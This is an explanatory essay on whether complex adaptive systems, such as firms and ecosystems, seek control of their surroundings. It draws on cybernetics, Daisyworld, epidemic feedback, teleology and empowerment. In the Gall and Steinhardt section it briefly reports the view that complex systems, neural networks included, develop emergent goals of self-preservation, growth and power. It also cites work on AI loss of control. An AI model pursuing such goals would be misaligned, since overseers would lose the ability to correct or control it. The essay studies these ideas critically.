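# Do complex systems seek control of their surroundings? Purpose without intent as an explanation

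## What does the hypothesis claim?

A complex adaptive system has many interacting parts that adjust to one another and to their surroundings. Firms, markets, ecosystems and the internet are the usual examples. The control hypothesis is the claim that such systems behave as if they seek more control over their environment in order to survive, whether or not anyone inside them has that aim. The idea has no established name because it has no founding text. It combines ideas from cybernetics (the study of feedback and regulation in machines, animals and organisations), evolutionary theory, organisation studies, the history of technology and the philosophy of explanation.

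Early in a twenty-year period, a hypothetical port authority buys the small railway that carries its containers inland, because the railway's owner is about to close the line. Some years later it gains a seat on the regional planning board, which needs someone who can forecast freight. By the end, its engineers are drafting the safety rules under which the state inspects the port, because the inspectorate has lost most of its own engineers. Each step had a sponsor and a sensible reason, but several directors came and went, and nobody planned the sequence. The port authority now decides a good deal that other people used to decide for it, and someone who compared only the first year with the last would probably say it had been after control all along.

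There are at least five ways to account for what happened:

- Somebody did plan it and hid the plan. The case as invented rules this out, but an outsider with only the public record could not.
- The members followed their own separate incentives. A director wanted a big purchase to her name, the engineers preferred rules that they could meet cheaply, and the sum of such choices enlarged the authority's reach.
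- It was coincidence. A failing railway, a vacant seat and an understaffed inspectorate happened to turn up near the same organisation.
- The observer reads the pattern in. Over the same years the port authority may also have sold its dredgers and lost a court case about harbour fees, and a story of growing control leaves those out.
- The port authority as a whole has a goal of control that none of its members holds.

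Only the last of these explanations is the control hypothesis, and it does not necessarily exclude the others. A system-level goal might work through the members' incentives, and coincidence might explain the railway but not the rules.

*Central perspective and debates in organization theory* (Astley and Van de Ven, 1983) sets out six debates, two of which cut across the list above. One is whether organisational forms change because organisations adapt from within or because the environment selects among them. The other is whether outside constraints determine organisational life or managers create it by strategic choice. If selection explains the pattern, the port authority need not have had a goal. Ports without a secure railway would have lost their traffic and closed, leaving only those that had bought one to study. This is called differential persistence, meaning that some kinds of system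 last longer than others, whether or not they reproduce. If managers' choices explain the pattern, a system-level goal may add little to the explanation.

### Environment, goal and control

A system's environment is everything outside its boundary that affects it or could be affected by it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how people and institutions keep or lose control, includes social, technical, economic and political surroundings as well as physical ones. This is right for a port, since a planning board can harm it as much as a storm can.

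The boundary is harder to define. Some collectives have no clear edge. Chin and colleagues point out that the field of mathematics may or may not include retired mathematicians. Even a clear boundary can move. Once the port authority buys the railway, the railway is no longer part of its environment, so the authority can set the timetable, but the timetable is no longer an outside event. The purchase gave the authority a lot of control over its environment if we use the first year's boundary, but none if we use the final year's. The sensible rule is to keep the boundary fixed from the start of the period. Otherwise a writer can count any acquisition for or against the hypothesis, whichever they prefer.

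Intent is a mental state in which someone represents an outcome and acts to bring it about. Someone intended to buy the railway, but no one intended the twenty-year sequence. A system-level goal is a state that the whole system tends to reach or keep despite disturbances, whether or not any member intends it. Negative feedback, a causal loop in which a deviation produces effects that reduce it, can be enough to produce such a goal.

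"Control" has at least two meanings here, which are often confused. Regulation is keeping a variable within limits despite disturbances. The organisation theorist Louis Pondy used this meaning when he described control systems as regulating behaviour to an external target. His examples were thermostats, heat-seeking missiles and homeostasis, the body's way of holding its temperature steady. Control over the environment is the capacity to determine what happens outside the system's boundary. A person who sweats on a hot day regulates their temperature without changing the weather. A port authority does something similar when it keeps six months of cash in reserve, but when it drafts its own safety rules, it controls part of its environment.

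Writers on systems often mention control of oneself and control of one's surroundings together. Kathia Castro Laszlo, in the encyclopedia entry *Systems Theory*, writes that complex open systems, as they evolve, become "more in control of themselves and of their environment". But a system could gain the first kind of control without the second. A port authority, for example, might become very good at managing its cash, spare cranes and stockpiles without affecting any outside event.

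Chin and colleagues define control in a third way, and deliberately avoid the idea of control "over" anything. They take being in control to mean being able to set goals and achieve them. The goals have to be plausibly attainable, the success has to be reliable, and the outcome must not be a foregone conclusion. They distinguish the entity that sets a goal from the system it uses to achieve it. A thermostat is only a system in this sense, because a person chose the temperature. In one of their examples, a farmer who cannot cook goes hungry despite a great harvest. Similarly, a port authority could own its railway, write its own rules and still fail to get containers off ships. Conversely, an authority that contracted with three competing railways might move every container on time while determining nothing about how any of the three was run.

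That definition suits Chin and colleagues' question but doesn't work for this one, because it includes goal-setting in control. Anyone who used it to measure the port authority's control would have assumed that the authority had a goal before asking whether it did. Chin and colleagues accept this kind of assumption. They write that the field of mathematics has the goal of discovering mathematical truths, although the field never set that goal, and that one can infer it from what mathematicians do. They concede that such attributions may be rather subjective but consider them good enough for their purpose, whereas the dispute over the control hypothesis is mostly about whether they are good enough.

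The condition that excludes foregone conclusions is still worth using. Wanting the sun to rise doesn't give anyone control over the sunrise. Similarly, if the state would have adopted the same crane rules whoever drafted them, drafting them gave the port authority no control, however important its official role appeared.

### Three claims in one

The hypothesis runs together three claims that can come apart.

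The pattern claim is that complex adaptive systems tend to gain control over their environment. Testing it is mostly a matter of counting cases, so one port authority is not enough; the count would have to cover many ports, including those that shrank or closed. In Laszlo's version, a system that can no longer hold steady either reorganises at a higher level or, in her word, "devolves". Leaving out the systems that devolved would produce an upward trend simply because of which cases were counted.

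The as-if claim is that treating the system as seeking control predicts its behaviour better than rival descriptions do. This claim can be false even when the system's control keeps growing. Suppose the state is cutting its budget and hands each duty it can no longer afford to the nearest solvent public body, so the port authority's control grows year after year. The state's budget would be the better guide to what the port authority will acquire next. If we assumed that it sought whatever would most increase its control, we would expect it to go after the customs service, which it never tries to get.

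The explanatory claim is that the system behaves as it does because the behaviour increases its control. This is a functional explanation, which accounts for why something exists or continues by citing one of its effects. The explanatory claim can be false even when the as-if claim is true. Suppose the port authority pays its directors a bonus for acquiring assets, and for twenty years the assets that earned a bonus also happened to increase its control. The rule "It will do whatever increases its control" would have predicted its behaviour very well. But if the bonus then changed to reward paying off debt, the directors would soon put the railway up for sale, because the bonus had kept them acquiring assets and the extra control had not.

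Physics has clearer examples of systems that are well described as if they had an aim, although they have none. Ludwig von Bertalanffy, the biologist who founded general system theory, observed in 1950 that some open systems, including certain inorganic ones, settle into the same steady state wherever they start. Asymmetric Leadership's *In which socio-technical open systems reach a limit* (2023) quotes his remark that they behave "as if the system 'knew'" the final state it had to reach. Treating the system as if it knew gives a correct prediction of the end state, even though the system has no knowledge.

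A system may seek control without gaining any. If a port authority spent twenty years bidding for a railway, a board seat and a say over its rules, and lost every time, it would still look very much like a seeker of control. A fair test therefore has to record attempts as well as gains.

The rival explanations conflict with different claims in the hypothesis. If the apparent pattern is only coincidence or selective observation, there is no tendency to explain. A hidden plan and the members' separate incentives are both compatible with a real pattern, but they give it a different cause. Showing that ports really do gain control would therefore count against the first two explanations but do little to rule out the other two.

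### Gall and Steinhardt

*Systemantics* (Gall, 1977) contains the plainest statement of something like the whole hypothesis. It is a half-joking treatise, first published in 1975 and listed as satire in its own catalogue entry, that lays down axioms for systems in general, from garbage collection to national governments. According to these axioms, systems grow, and as they grow they encroach. They also develop goals of their own the instant they come into being, and those goals come first. Gall distinguishes three things that people call a system's goal: the purpose its designer or manager states, what the system really does, and the goals of the system itself. The first of the system's own goals, he says, is to maintain itself.

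Gall's examples don't fully support his axioms. He lists two cases as encroachment: manufacturers who leave the customer to assemble the product, and a tax office that makes taxpayers work out their own tax. Both are closer to pushing work onto outsiders than to controlling them, although a tax office that can make millions of people fill in forms does some of each. His example for goals is the American Selective Service System, which went on registering young men long after the draft had ended. When a system carries on regardless of circumstances, Gall writes, "we may be sure" that it is pursuing inner goals. But he had just classed the same behaviour as inertia, which is enough to explain it, since an office with a budget, staff and forms will keep registering people until someone stops it.

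Gall announces that the system has a will to live, then allows that philosophers may object and immediately retreats to the claim that it behaves as if it had one. His glossary adds that systems cannot think at all. It also recommends stating the axiom first, then showing that it applies everywhere "with only apparent exceptions". This is deliberate and very good satire of a way of arguing about systems, and nobody should cite the book as evidence for the axioms.

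Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, took up Gall's idea in 2023, without the humour. He argued that complex adaptive systems have two hallmarks: behaviour at one scale does not easily reduce to behaviour at a smaller one, and the parts continually respond to each other. As a result, the goals a system pursues in practice can differ from its official aims, as when managers harm the organisation to get promoted. They can also differ from its members' aims, since well-intentioned people can do harm as a group. Some goals are nevertheless common, and he named two, self-preservation and growth. Evolutionary pressure explains them in biology, but Steinhardt thought that they also occur in most companies and bureaucracies. He concluded that complex systems need constant checks to keep them from encroaching on other domains. His larger purpose was to argue that neural networks are complex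 adaptive systems too.

This comes close to the control hypothesis but falls short of it, because a system can preserve itself and grow without controlling its surroundings. A port authority can survive by shrinking to its one profitable quay, and it can double its tonnage while two shipping lines dictate its prices. Steinhardt added that many emergent goals centre on acquiring power or resources, which would bring his claim closer to the hypothesis, but he supported the general claim with examples rather than a count of organisations that grew, shrank or dissolved. One of his best examples is about regulation. At times during the Covid-19 pandemic, he observed, people behaved as if they were collectively aiming for a reproduction number (the average number of people each infected person infects) of about 1, because they grew careless when cases fell and took care when cases rose. Nobody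 intended that goal, and the variable it holds steady is inside the society rather than in its surroundings.

A reader who replied to Steinhardt called the reasoning partly circular. People tend to call a system complex when they find it hard to understand, and they cannot easily control what they do not understand, so "complex systems are hard to control" is close to true by definition. The same reader objected that the examples mostly showed a single attempt at control, whereas someone who tries repeatedly can learn from each failure. Both objections concern how hard it is for outsiders to control a system, and do not directly address the idea that systems gain control over their surroundings.

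The control hypothesis also has a circularity problem, and probably a worse one. MacGill's *The Life Cycle of a Complex Adaptive System* defines complex adaptive systems as those that can change their state to better survive and thrive, and credits even the most basic of them with a will to live and a purpose. Under that definition, nobody could discover that complex adaptive systems act to survive, because any system that didn't would not count as one. *Complex Adaptive Systems*, by the computer scientist John Holland, makes a safer claim that doesn't assume these systems have aims. It argues that they can continue to exist only if they keep adapting to an environment that constantly produces novelty.

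Adaptation is not evidence of a goal either. The New England Complex Systems Institute (NECSI) makes this point about Gaia, a name for the biosphere that likens its responses to those of an organism trying to survive. NECSI notes that even a chemical reaction shows the basic adaptive response involved. This is why the definition of a complex adaptive system requires only that its parts adjust to one another and to their surroundings, and doesn't mention survival or control. Leaving those out makes it possible for the pattern claim to be false. A port authority that sold its railway, left the planning board, accepted whatever rules the state set and outlasted its more acquisitive neighbours would still be a complex adaptive system, and it would count against the hypothesis.

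## How can a system have a goal that nobody intends?

The standard account of goals without intent starts with *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, in which Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) argued that some machines have purposes of their own and tried to say what such a purpose consists of. The idea grew out of war work by Wiener and Bigelow, who, according to Pickering in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, had been trying to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it.

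"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943), by Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, ignores an object's insides and considers only how its effects on its surroundings relate to their effects on it. The paper defines behaviour as purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a final condition, in which the object reaches a definite relation to some other object or event. A clock doesn't meet this definition, even though its maker had a purpose, because its hands don't move towards any final condition. A gun doesn't meet it either, because someone can fire it at random. A torpedo that homes in on a ship does meet it.

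"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" admits that "may be interpreted" is vague. It defines a narrower class of behaviour more exactly, calling behaviour teleological when the remaining distance from the goal steers the object, which is negative feedback. The paper also counts some behaviour without negative feedback as purposeful, so the common summary that purpose simply is negative feedback is slightly too strong. For example, a snake strikes at a frog too fast for anything the frog does to correct the strike, but the paper still classes the strike as purposeful. It requires only that some signal from the goal direct the behaviour at some time.

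The paper also answered an old objection to talk of purposes, that it puts causes after their effects, as if a ship could pull a torpedo towards it before being hit. In a feedback loop, the present error causes each correction, so the cause still comes before the effect. A fully deterministic machine can therefore be teleological.

### Once round the loop

*The Things We Do* uses the toilet cistern as an example of a feedback device and compares it with the ancient water clock of Ktesibios, which needed a constant water level to keep time. In the cistern, a float on the water is attached to an arm that works the inlet valve. When someone flushes, the water level drops and the float sinks, opening the valve. Water runs in and lifts the float until the valve closes, so the drop in level causes the inflow that reverses it. If a rising float opened the valve further instead, the feedback would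 be positive and the bathroom would flood.

If the cistern has a slow leak, the level settles a little below full, at the height where the valve lets in as much water as escapes. No part of the cistern detects the leak, but the loop compensates for most of it. If someone bends the arm, the cistern will hold a different level just as well.

Delay can make a system that corrects its own errors miss its goal. Rosenblueth and colleagues imagined a machine that steers towards a moving light and overshoots. The light is now far to the other side, so the machine turns back harder and overshoots by more, until it misses altogether. They compared this to patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain, whose hands swing more and more widely as they bring a glass of water to their mouths. Prediction helps, as when a cat runs towards where the mouse is going to be. A port authority that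 orders cranes whenever its quays are crowded, and waits three years for delivery, may have too few in every boom and too many in every slump. It would still have a goal, so a system's failure to hold a variable steady does not prove that it lacks that goal.

The cistern is an imperfect example of a goal that nobody intends, because a plumber chose the water level. Its goal could just be the plumber's intention, built into the device.

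### The homeostat

In the 1940s, the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built the homeostat, a machine whose behaviour, at least, nobody chose. It had four units, each with a magnet that could swing from side to side. The position of each magnet affected the others through electrical connections, and switches changed those connections. Strix Research's *Ashby Design for a Brain* gives the number of possible wirings as 390,625 (25⁴).

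The homeostat has two loops. In the inner loop, the magnets push each other about, and whether they settle depends on the wiring. The outer loop concerns what Ashby called essential variables, which in an animal would be quantities such as body temperature that must stay within limits for it to live. When an essential variable goes outside its limits, a switch moves and changes the wiring at random, which *A Mobile Homeostat with Three Degrees of Freedom* describes as effectively creating a new machine. If the new wiring also fails, the switch moves again. According to Principia Cybernetica Web's *Homeostat*, the machine comes to rest only when its behaviour keeps the variable within limits.

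In one trial Ashby reversed one unit's effect on another by hand. The corrections now made every deviation worse, and the magnets swung out of range. The switches then stepped through new settings until one of them reversed a different connection, which cancelled out his change. In another trial he trained the machine by forcing a magnet to an extreme position whenever the machine gave the response he had forbidden. After two such punishments, the machine gave the response he wanted.

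No random change is likely to be better than the one before. The machine ends up with a wiring that works because it keeps changing until it has one. Ashby chose the limits, but neither he nor any part of the machine chose the wiring. Something similar could happen in a port authority that changes its directors, tariffs and shift patterns until its cash recovers and then stops changing them, even if nobody there understands why the last arrangement worked.

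This is a slow way to search. Ten units with 25 settings each would have about 95 trillion wirings, so a large organisation could hardly adapt this way unless its departments adapted more or less separately. Ashby thought that many organisms work on the same principle as his machine. In a lecture, Di Paolo (2006) agreed that this would explain adaptation well if true, but noted that the actual mechanisms in organisms had yet to be specified.

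### Daisyworld

Daisyworld is an imaginary planet on which nobody sets even the limits. Watson and Lovelock (1983), in *Biological homeostasis of the global environment*, described it with a few equations. It was a reply to critics of the Gaia hypothesis, who, as InTeGrate's *Unit 4 Reading* tells it, did not believe that simple organisms could act with such an organised "purpose". The planet has no clouds, and only black daisies and white daisies grow on it. In words, the equations are these:

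- The area that each species covers grows or shrinks in proportion to its present size. The rate of change is the free ground multiplied by the species' growth rate, minus a death rate of 0.3.
- The growth rate depends on the local temperature. It peaks at 1 when the temperature is 22.5 °C and falls along a parabola to zero at 5 °C and 40 °C.
- The planet's mean temperature is the one at which it radiates as much heat as it absorbs. Black daisies reflect a quarter of the sunlight, bare ground half and white daisies three-quarters.
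- A patch is warmer than the planet's mean if it is darker than the planet's average, and cooler if it is lighter. With the paper's values, black daisies are always 10 °C warmer than white ones.

Suppose both species survive and neither area is changing. For each species, free ground times growth rate must equal the death rate. Both have the same free ground and death rate, so their growth rates must be equal. The growth curve is symmetrical and the black daisies are 10 °C warmer than the white ones, so the black daisies must be at 27.5 °C, 5 °C above the best temperature for growth, and the white ones at 17.5 °C, 5 °C below it.

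That calculation doesn't include the brightness of the sun. At those temperatures the growth rate is about 0.92, so daisies cover two-thirds of the planet however bright the sun is, and only the mix of black and white daisies changes. When the sun brightens, the black daisies get too hot and the white ones get closer to their best temperature. White daisies spread, the planet reflects more light, and the temperature comes back down.

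With the paper's values, both species can survive while the sun brightens by about 80 per cent. Over that range a lifeless planet would warm from about 5 °C to about 50 °C, but Daisyworld cools from about 26 °C to about 19 °C. Watson and Lovelock proved that the mean temperature must fall as long as both species survive. They also pointed out that "no physically real reference temperature exists within the system". This is true in the sense that the planet has no thermostat and the temperatures that the loop holds steady are not the best ones for either species, although the growth curve does peak at 22.5 °C.

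Watson and Lovelock then tried to break the loop. They let white clouds form above the black daisies, so that black daisies cooled the planet instead of warming it. The white daisies died out, but the black ones alone kept the temperature steady. This works because daisies grow fastest at an intermediate temperature. Whichever way they push the temperature, it eventually reaches a range where more daisies mean slower growth.

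Watson and Lovelock designed the imaginary planet Daisyworld to show regulation without foresight, and warned readers that it was not a model of the Earth. It proves that such regulation is possible, but not that it is common. It also makes it hard to separate regulation from control over the environment, because the distinction depends on where we draw the system's boundary. If we draw it around the whole planet, the daisies are part of a system that regulates itself. If we draw it around the daisies alone, they jointly determine the temperature of their surroundings without trying to.

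### An epidemic that hovers

Steinhardt's pandemic example works in much the same way, but the parts of the system are people, who do have intentions. *Homeostatic behavioural response to COVID-19 infections returns R to a set-point* (Costello, Watts and Howe, 2022) assumes that each person accepts a certain daily risk of infection and adjusts their contacts to stay close to it. If each contact becomes twice as risky, they see half as many people. The sum of these risks is the number of new infections the population will tolerate per day. While infections stay near that number, the reproduction number, R, stays near 1, although people only wanted to avoid illness without giving up too much of their lives.

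Suppose a town tolerates 1,000 new infections in each round of transmission, and then the government closes the bars, which lowers the tolerated number to 400. New infections might run 1,000, 700, 490, 400, 400. R is each number divided by the one before, so it would be 0.7, 0.7, about 0.8 and then 1 again. When the bars reopen, R rises above 1 for a few rounds and returns to 1 once infections are back at 1,000. Anyone who looked only at R a couple of months after either decision would conclude that the decision had made no difference, although closing the bars had cut new infections by 60 per cent.

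Costello and colleagues found a median R of 1.0 across 187 countries. After they removed days on which countries reported no cases, the median was 1.02 in countries with stricter-than-average restrictions and 1.0 in the others, but the difference was not significant.

This is weaker evidence than it looks. If five days pass between one infection and the next, an epidemic that grows a thousandfold in two years still has an average R of only about 1.05, so almost any epidemic that lasts for years will have an R near 1, whatever people do. The paper also predicts that a certain ratio of successive changes in case numbers should follow a standard Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails. The fit was excellent, but the same curve appears whenever successive changes are independent, equally variable and normally distributed around zero. Case numbers that drifted at random,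 with no level to return to, would also meet that condition. A better test would be to disturb the number of infections and see whether changes in behaviour brought it back.

The mechanism is still plausible, and models that represent it in different ways give similar results. In *Individual risk-aversion responses tune epidemics to critical transmissibility (R=1)* (2021), R swings above and below 1 by less with each wave, but doesn't generally settle at exactly 1. In *Long-term Coexistence of Epidemics and Risk Awareness* (2026), people's caution reduces the long-run level of infection by 73 per cent compared with a model in which they don't react. Most of the reduction comes from healthy people withdrawing rather than infected people isolating. Caution can never eliminate the disease in that model, because people become less careful as infections fall. A health minister who wanted to keep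 R well below 1 until the disease was gone would be working against this feedback.

### The marble in the bowl

The philosopher Ernest Nagel relied on two signs to identify goal-directed behaviour. Behaviour is plastic if the system can reach the same state by different routes or from different starting points. It is persistent if the system adjusts when something threatens to keep it from that state. Daisyworld shows both signs, as do a mammal's kidneys and muscles, which together keep its blood at about 90 per cent water.

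A marble in a bowl does this too, since it rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the rim and rolls back if someone nudges it. Bedau calls this the equilibrium problem in *Goal-directed systems and the good*. Nagel himself conceded that if every such system counted as goal-directed, nearly every process would have a goal and the idea would be useless.

Nagel eventually answered that in a goal-directed system the correction must match the disturbance because of how the system is put together, not just because of the laws of nature. His example was the Watt governor, a pair of spinning weights that throttles a steam engine when it runs too fast. If someone unhitches the governor, the engine can run at any speed, whatever the angle of the weights. Bedau replied that the same is true of the marble, since it stops rolling back if someone smashes the bowl.

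Another answer is that the marble is too simple. Bedau therefore made a pendulum more and more complicated. He hung it from a balloon on a rubber band, put an electromagnet underneath, and let the length of the band depend on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge. These changes made the connection between disturbance and correction very indirect, but the pendulum still doesn't seem to have a goal.

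The 1943 paper suggests another answer to Bedau's objection. Rosenblueth and colleagues counted behaviour as purposeful only if it was active, meaning that the object supplies the energy for it, as a torpedo does with its motor. This excludes the marble, which has no motor, but it probably doesn't exclude a pendulum with a powered electromagnet, so the objection still stands.

### Whose good?

Bedau concluded that the marble has no goal because reaching the bottom has no value for anything. He asked readers to imagine an animal whose organ of balance is a marble-like object in a bowl-like one. The physics is the same, but the marble's behaviour now benefits the animal, and it seems natural to say that the organ serves a goal. Something can be good for a thing in this sense only if the thing has interests of its own, whatever outsiders may want from it. Bedau thinks that a plant has such interests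 and that water promotes them. The vortex in a draining bath also needs a flow of water to keep going, but the water isn't good for it.

This would rule out the epidemic, because an R of 1 is a by-product and no one benefits from infections holding steady rather than falling. Daisyworld is less clear. Its temperature suits the daisies, and Bedau counts plants among the things that have interests, but in that case the daisies are the beneficiaries and the planet itself has no goal.

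Bedau does not say whether organisations have interests. A port authority lasts only while ships, fees and staff keep passing through it, so it is a bit like both a plant and the vortex. If it went bankrupt, its employees would lose their jobs and its creditors their money, but it is hard to say whether the port authority itself would lose anything. Anyone who accepts Bedau's criterion and thinks it would lose nothing has to deny that the port authority has a goal, however persistent its behaviour is.

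Some philosophers of biology have tried to do without a separate theory of value. *On the naturalisation of teleology* (García-Valdecasas, 2021) examines the version developed by Alvaro Moreno, Matteo Mossio and Leonardo Bich. They argue that an organism contains many structures that channel its flows of matter and energy, and that each structure lasts only because the others help to maintain it. The organism's activity keeps it in existence, so we can legitimately cite that activity to explain why it continues to exist. A port authority loosely fits this description, since its fees pay for engineers who maintain the cranes that bring in the fees.

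García-Valdecasas objects that Moreno and Mossio's account describes a loop without identifying anything that benefits from it. Suppose molecule A speeds up the production of B, B does the same for C, and C for A. The three sustain one another, but it isn't clear what benefits, because the new molecules are not the old ones and "the set" is just an abstraction. He thinks an organism also needs a higher-order constraint that unites the other constraints and works against the break-up of the whole. Moreno and Mossio could reply that the parts of an organism depend on each other far more closely than three chemicals do, and that asking for a beneficiary as well assumes that purpose requires one. They meant to explain purpose without using the vocabulary of value.

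If García-Valdecasas is right, the result for organisations is slightly odd. A port authority might well meet his stricter condition, because its board can close any department to keep the whole solvent. But the board does this knowingly, so the part of the organisation that best fits his account of a beneficiary would be one where somebody does intend the goal.

### Direction from outside

In *Resolving teleology's false dilemma* (2023), the philosopher Gunnar Babcock and the biologist Daniel McShea argue that a goal-directed thing always gets its direction from a larger structure that encloses it, which they call a field. Their example is a bacterium in a pond where a nutrient is spreading through the water. The bacterium's internal machinery can detect the nutrient and drive its tail, but contains no information about where the nutrient is strongest. That information comes from the nutrient's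 gradient in the water. This explains why the bacterium's behaviour is persistent and plastic. The gradient extends all round the bacterium, so it can guide the bacterium again after a collision with a grain of sand, and can guide it from many starting points.

They treat persistence and plasticity as signs of goal-directedness, not as its definition. A marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl would presumably still count as goal-directed, though, because they say that gravity directs a billiard ball down into a pocket. Bedau would regard that as a fatal flaw, but they intend their theory to cover purely physical systems.

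Rosenblueth and colleagues argued in 1943 that a homing torpedo's purpose is intrinsic to the machine, whereas in Babcock and McShea's field theory the sound coming from the ship guides the torpedo. Both descriptions are open to objection. A torpedo in silent water has nothing to home in on, but the sound doesn't determine whether the torpedo goes towards the ship or away from it, since an engineer could reverse its direction by swapping two wires.

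Field theory matters for the control hypothesis because Babcock and McShea apply it broadly enough to count even an advertising campaign as a field. On this view, a shrinking state that hands its duties to the nearest solvent body could be the field, with the port authority moving through it. The port authority would keep gaining control by various routes, but the state's budget would set the direction. Fields can also lie inside a system and act on its parts, as hormones do in an animal. A bonus scheme covering the whole port authority might direct its managers in the same way. An observer who saw only the acquisitions could not tell which of these was causing them.

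### A held variable

Feedback alone does not lead a system towards more control. A cistern's valve shuts when the cistern is full. The homeostat stops rewiring itself once its essential variables are back within limits, and people go back to the pub when they see disease cases fall. Daisies cover the same two-thirds of Daisyworld whether the sun is bright or dim. Lenton and Lovelock (2001) found that the range over which daisies regulate the temperature can widen, but this requires mutation and natural selection.

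For a loop to produce ever more control, either the variable it holds would have to be control itself, with a target always out of reach, or positive feedback would have to make each acquisition help make the next possible. A regulator might also need a wider range of responses to cope with disturbances in harsher surroundings, a requirement Ashby later studied as requisite variety. Having a goal doesn't imply any of these conditions. A port authority that always tops up its reserve to six months' cash has a goal in the full sense of the 1943 paper, and it could keep doing that for a century without taking control of anything around it, such as a railway.

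## Why would a system seek more control instead of just staying steady?

A port authority with six months' cash can survive a slump, but the cash won't reopen a closed railway. Some threats need a different response, and others are easier to remove at their source than to keep surviving. This suggests how staying in existence could lead a system to gain control of its surroundings. Four pieces of mathematics could turn this suggestion into an argument. One sets a limit on what any regulator can do, and the other three are about keeping options open.

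### Six troubles and two responses

Ashby, who built the homeostat, described regulation as a game with a table of outcomes. The disturbance picks a row. The regulator sees the row and picks a column, and the cell where they meet gives the outcome. A good regulator gets much the same outcome whichever row the disturbance picks.

Suppose a port authority faces six kinds of trouble and has two responses. The delays to cargo in this table are invented.

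| Disturbance | Delay if it moves ships to another quay | Delay if it pays for night shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Storm | 0 days | 1 day |
| Broken crane | 1 day | 0 days |
| Strike | 2 days | 3 days |
| Silted channel | 3 days | 2 days |
| Power cut | 4 days | 5 days |
| Railway closure | 5 days | 4 days |

If the port authority picks the better response each time, the delays are 0, 0, 2, 2, 4 and 4 days. That leaves three possible outcomes, and no other plan leaves fewer. Each delay appears at most once under each response in the table. With two responses, the port authority can therefore bring at most two of the six disturbances to the same outcome, so there must be at least three outcomes. With three responses the minimum would be two outcomes, and with six it would be one.

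This is Ashby's law of requisite variety. It is often written with logarithms, which turn the division into a subtraction. Six disturbances have log₂ 6, or 2.58, bits of variety, and two responses have 1 bit. The difference is 1.58 bits, which is log₂ 3.

The proof requires that different disturbances give different outcomes under any one response. Real systems often don't meet this condition. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* therefore subtracts a further term for buffering, meaning anything that absorbs disturbances without a response. A tortoise's shell, for example, makes many different blows equally harmless. If the port authority keeps enough stock on the quay to cover four days' delay, all six troubles in the table have the same result for its customers, even though it still has only two responses.

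Gershenson (2014), in *Requisite Variety, Autopoiesis, and Self-organization*, uses a stronger version of the law of requisite variety, in which a controller needs at least as much variety as whatever it controls. He concludes that systems are viable if they are more complex than their environment. Principia Cybernetica Web rejects the strong version, citing as a counterexample a bacterium that can only increase or decrease the rate of its random movements. This is usually enough to find food and escape poisons in quite a complex environment.

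Even the correct version of the law falls well short of supporting the control hypothesis. To reduce the number of outcomes, a regulator can add responses, add buffers or reduce the number of disturbances. Only the last could require control over the environment, as when the port authority buys the railway so that nobody else can close it. The law doesn't imply that buying the railway is better than building a bigger warehouse, or that three outcomes are too many, since customers may not mind waiting four days.

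Gershenson's example shows how much a system can gain from better responses alone. He and his colleagues compared traffic lights that adapt to the traffic with lights that don't. The adaptive lights came close to the theoretical best performance at every traffic density without controlling any extra streets. Gershenson also mentions a recommendation from work on organisations that goes against the control hypothesis: a controller should try to increase the variety in its environment when there is too little.

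### Counting reachable squares

Empowerment measures how much a system could do, whereas requisite variety measures what a regulator needs. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed empowerment in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005) as a general-purpose measure of how good a situation is for an agent, meaning anything that senses and acts. They noticed that animals compete for status, that people and "even states" want money and power, and that good players of the board game Othello try to keep many moves available. They thought the aim in each case is to be able to do many different things later.

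Empowerment is the maximum information that an agent's actions can carry to its later sensor readings:

E = max I(A; S)

Here A is a sequence of actions, S is the sensor reading after it, and I is the mutual information, the average number of bits of information the reading provides about the actions. The maximum is over all probability distributions the agent could use to choose its actions. If the actions fully determine the reading, E is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different readings the agent can produce.

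An agent on a square grid can move to any of the four neighbouring cells or stay where it is, and it can sense its position. In the open it can reach five cells in one step, so its empowerment is log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. In a corner, walls block two of the moves, so it can reach only three cells and its empowerment is log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. An agent that acts to increase its empowerment would therefore leave the corner.

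The agent's empowerment is higher when measured over more steps. In five steps it can reach 61 cells in the open, which is 5.93 bits. Klyubin and colleagues then put a box on the grid. A box that the agent can't move gets in its way and lowers its empowerment slightly, to 5.86 bits at worst. A box that it can push raises its empowerment to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent can now control the box's final position as well as its own. This gain disappears if the agent can't sense the box.

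The pushable box is a fairly good model of the port authority's railway. But an agent also gains empowerment by leaving the corner, which changes only its own position, so empowerment is not the same as control over the environment. A port authority that could move down the coast to a place with three railways would gain empowerment without controlling any of them. It could also affect its surroundings without gaining empowerment, for example if its dredging wore away a beach twenty miles off and nobody at the port ever found out.

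### From options to survival

Having more options may help a system survive by making it better prepared. In *Empowerment*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) use the example of a corkscrew. Most people would say it is better to own one, even with no bottle to open and without working out how it would affect their chances of living longer. Salge and colleagues suggest that people use how prepared they are as a rough substitute for that calculation. Empowerment is meant to measure preparedness, and preparedness is meant to indicate future survival and reproduction, but either link could fail.

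Death reduces empowerment to zero if, as Klyubin and colleagues assume, all of a dead agent's actions have the same effect. An agent that maximises empowerment will therefore tend to avoid predators. But low empowerment doesn't imply death. A bacterial spore can do almost nothing and may last for years.

*Empowerment*, a second 2005 paper by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, gives an example in which a trait can increase empowerment without being useful. A species has eyes but lives where there is no light. If sensing uses resources, selection for empowerment would tend to remove the eyes. But if the animal can produce a flash that its eyes can see, selection for empowerment would keep both the eyes and the flash, even if flashing in the dark is no use to it. Similarly, a department that issues forms and counts how many come back has a measurable effect on the world but may contribute nothing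 to its organisation's survival.

Salge and colleagues set out two biological hypotheses. The first is that evolution has produced organisms that behave as if they were maximising empowerment when they have no specific goal. The second is that evolution raises the average empowerment of organisms. They considered the work up to 2013 inconclusive on both. The first hypothesis resembles the as-if claim about complex systems, and Salge and colleagues are careful not to suggest that animals really compute their empowerment. Its restriction to cases without a specific goal matters a lot for firms, since a port authority, for example, nearly always has the specific goal of unloading ships.

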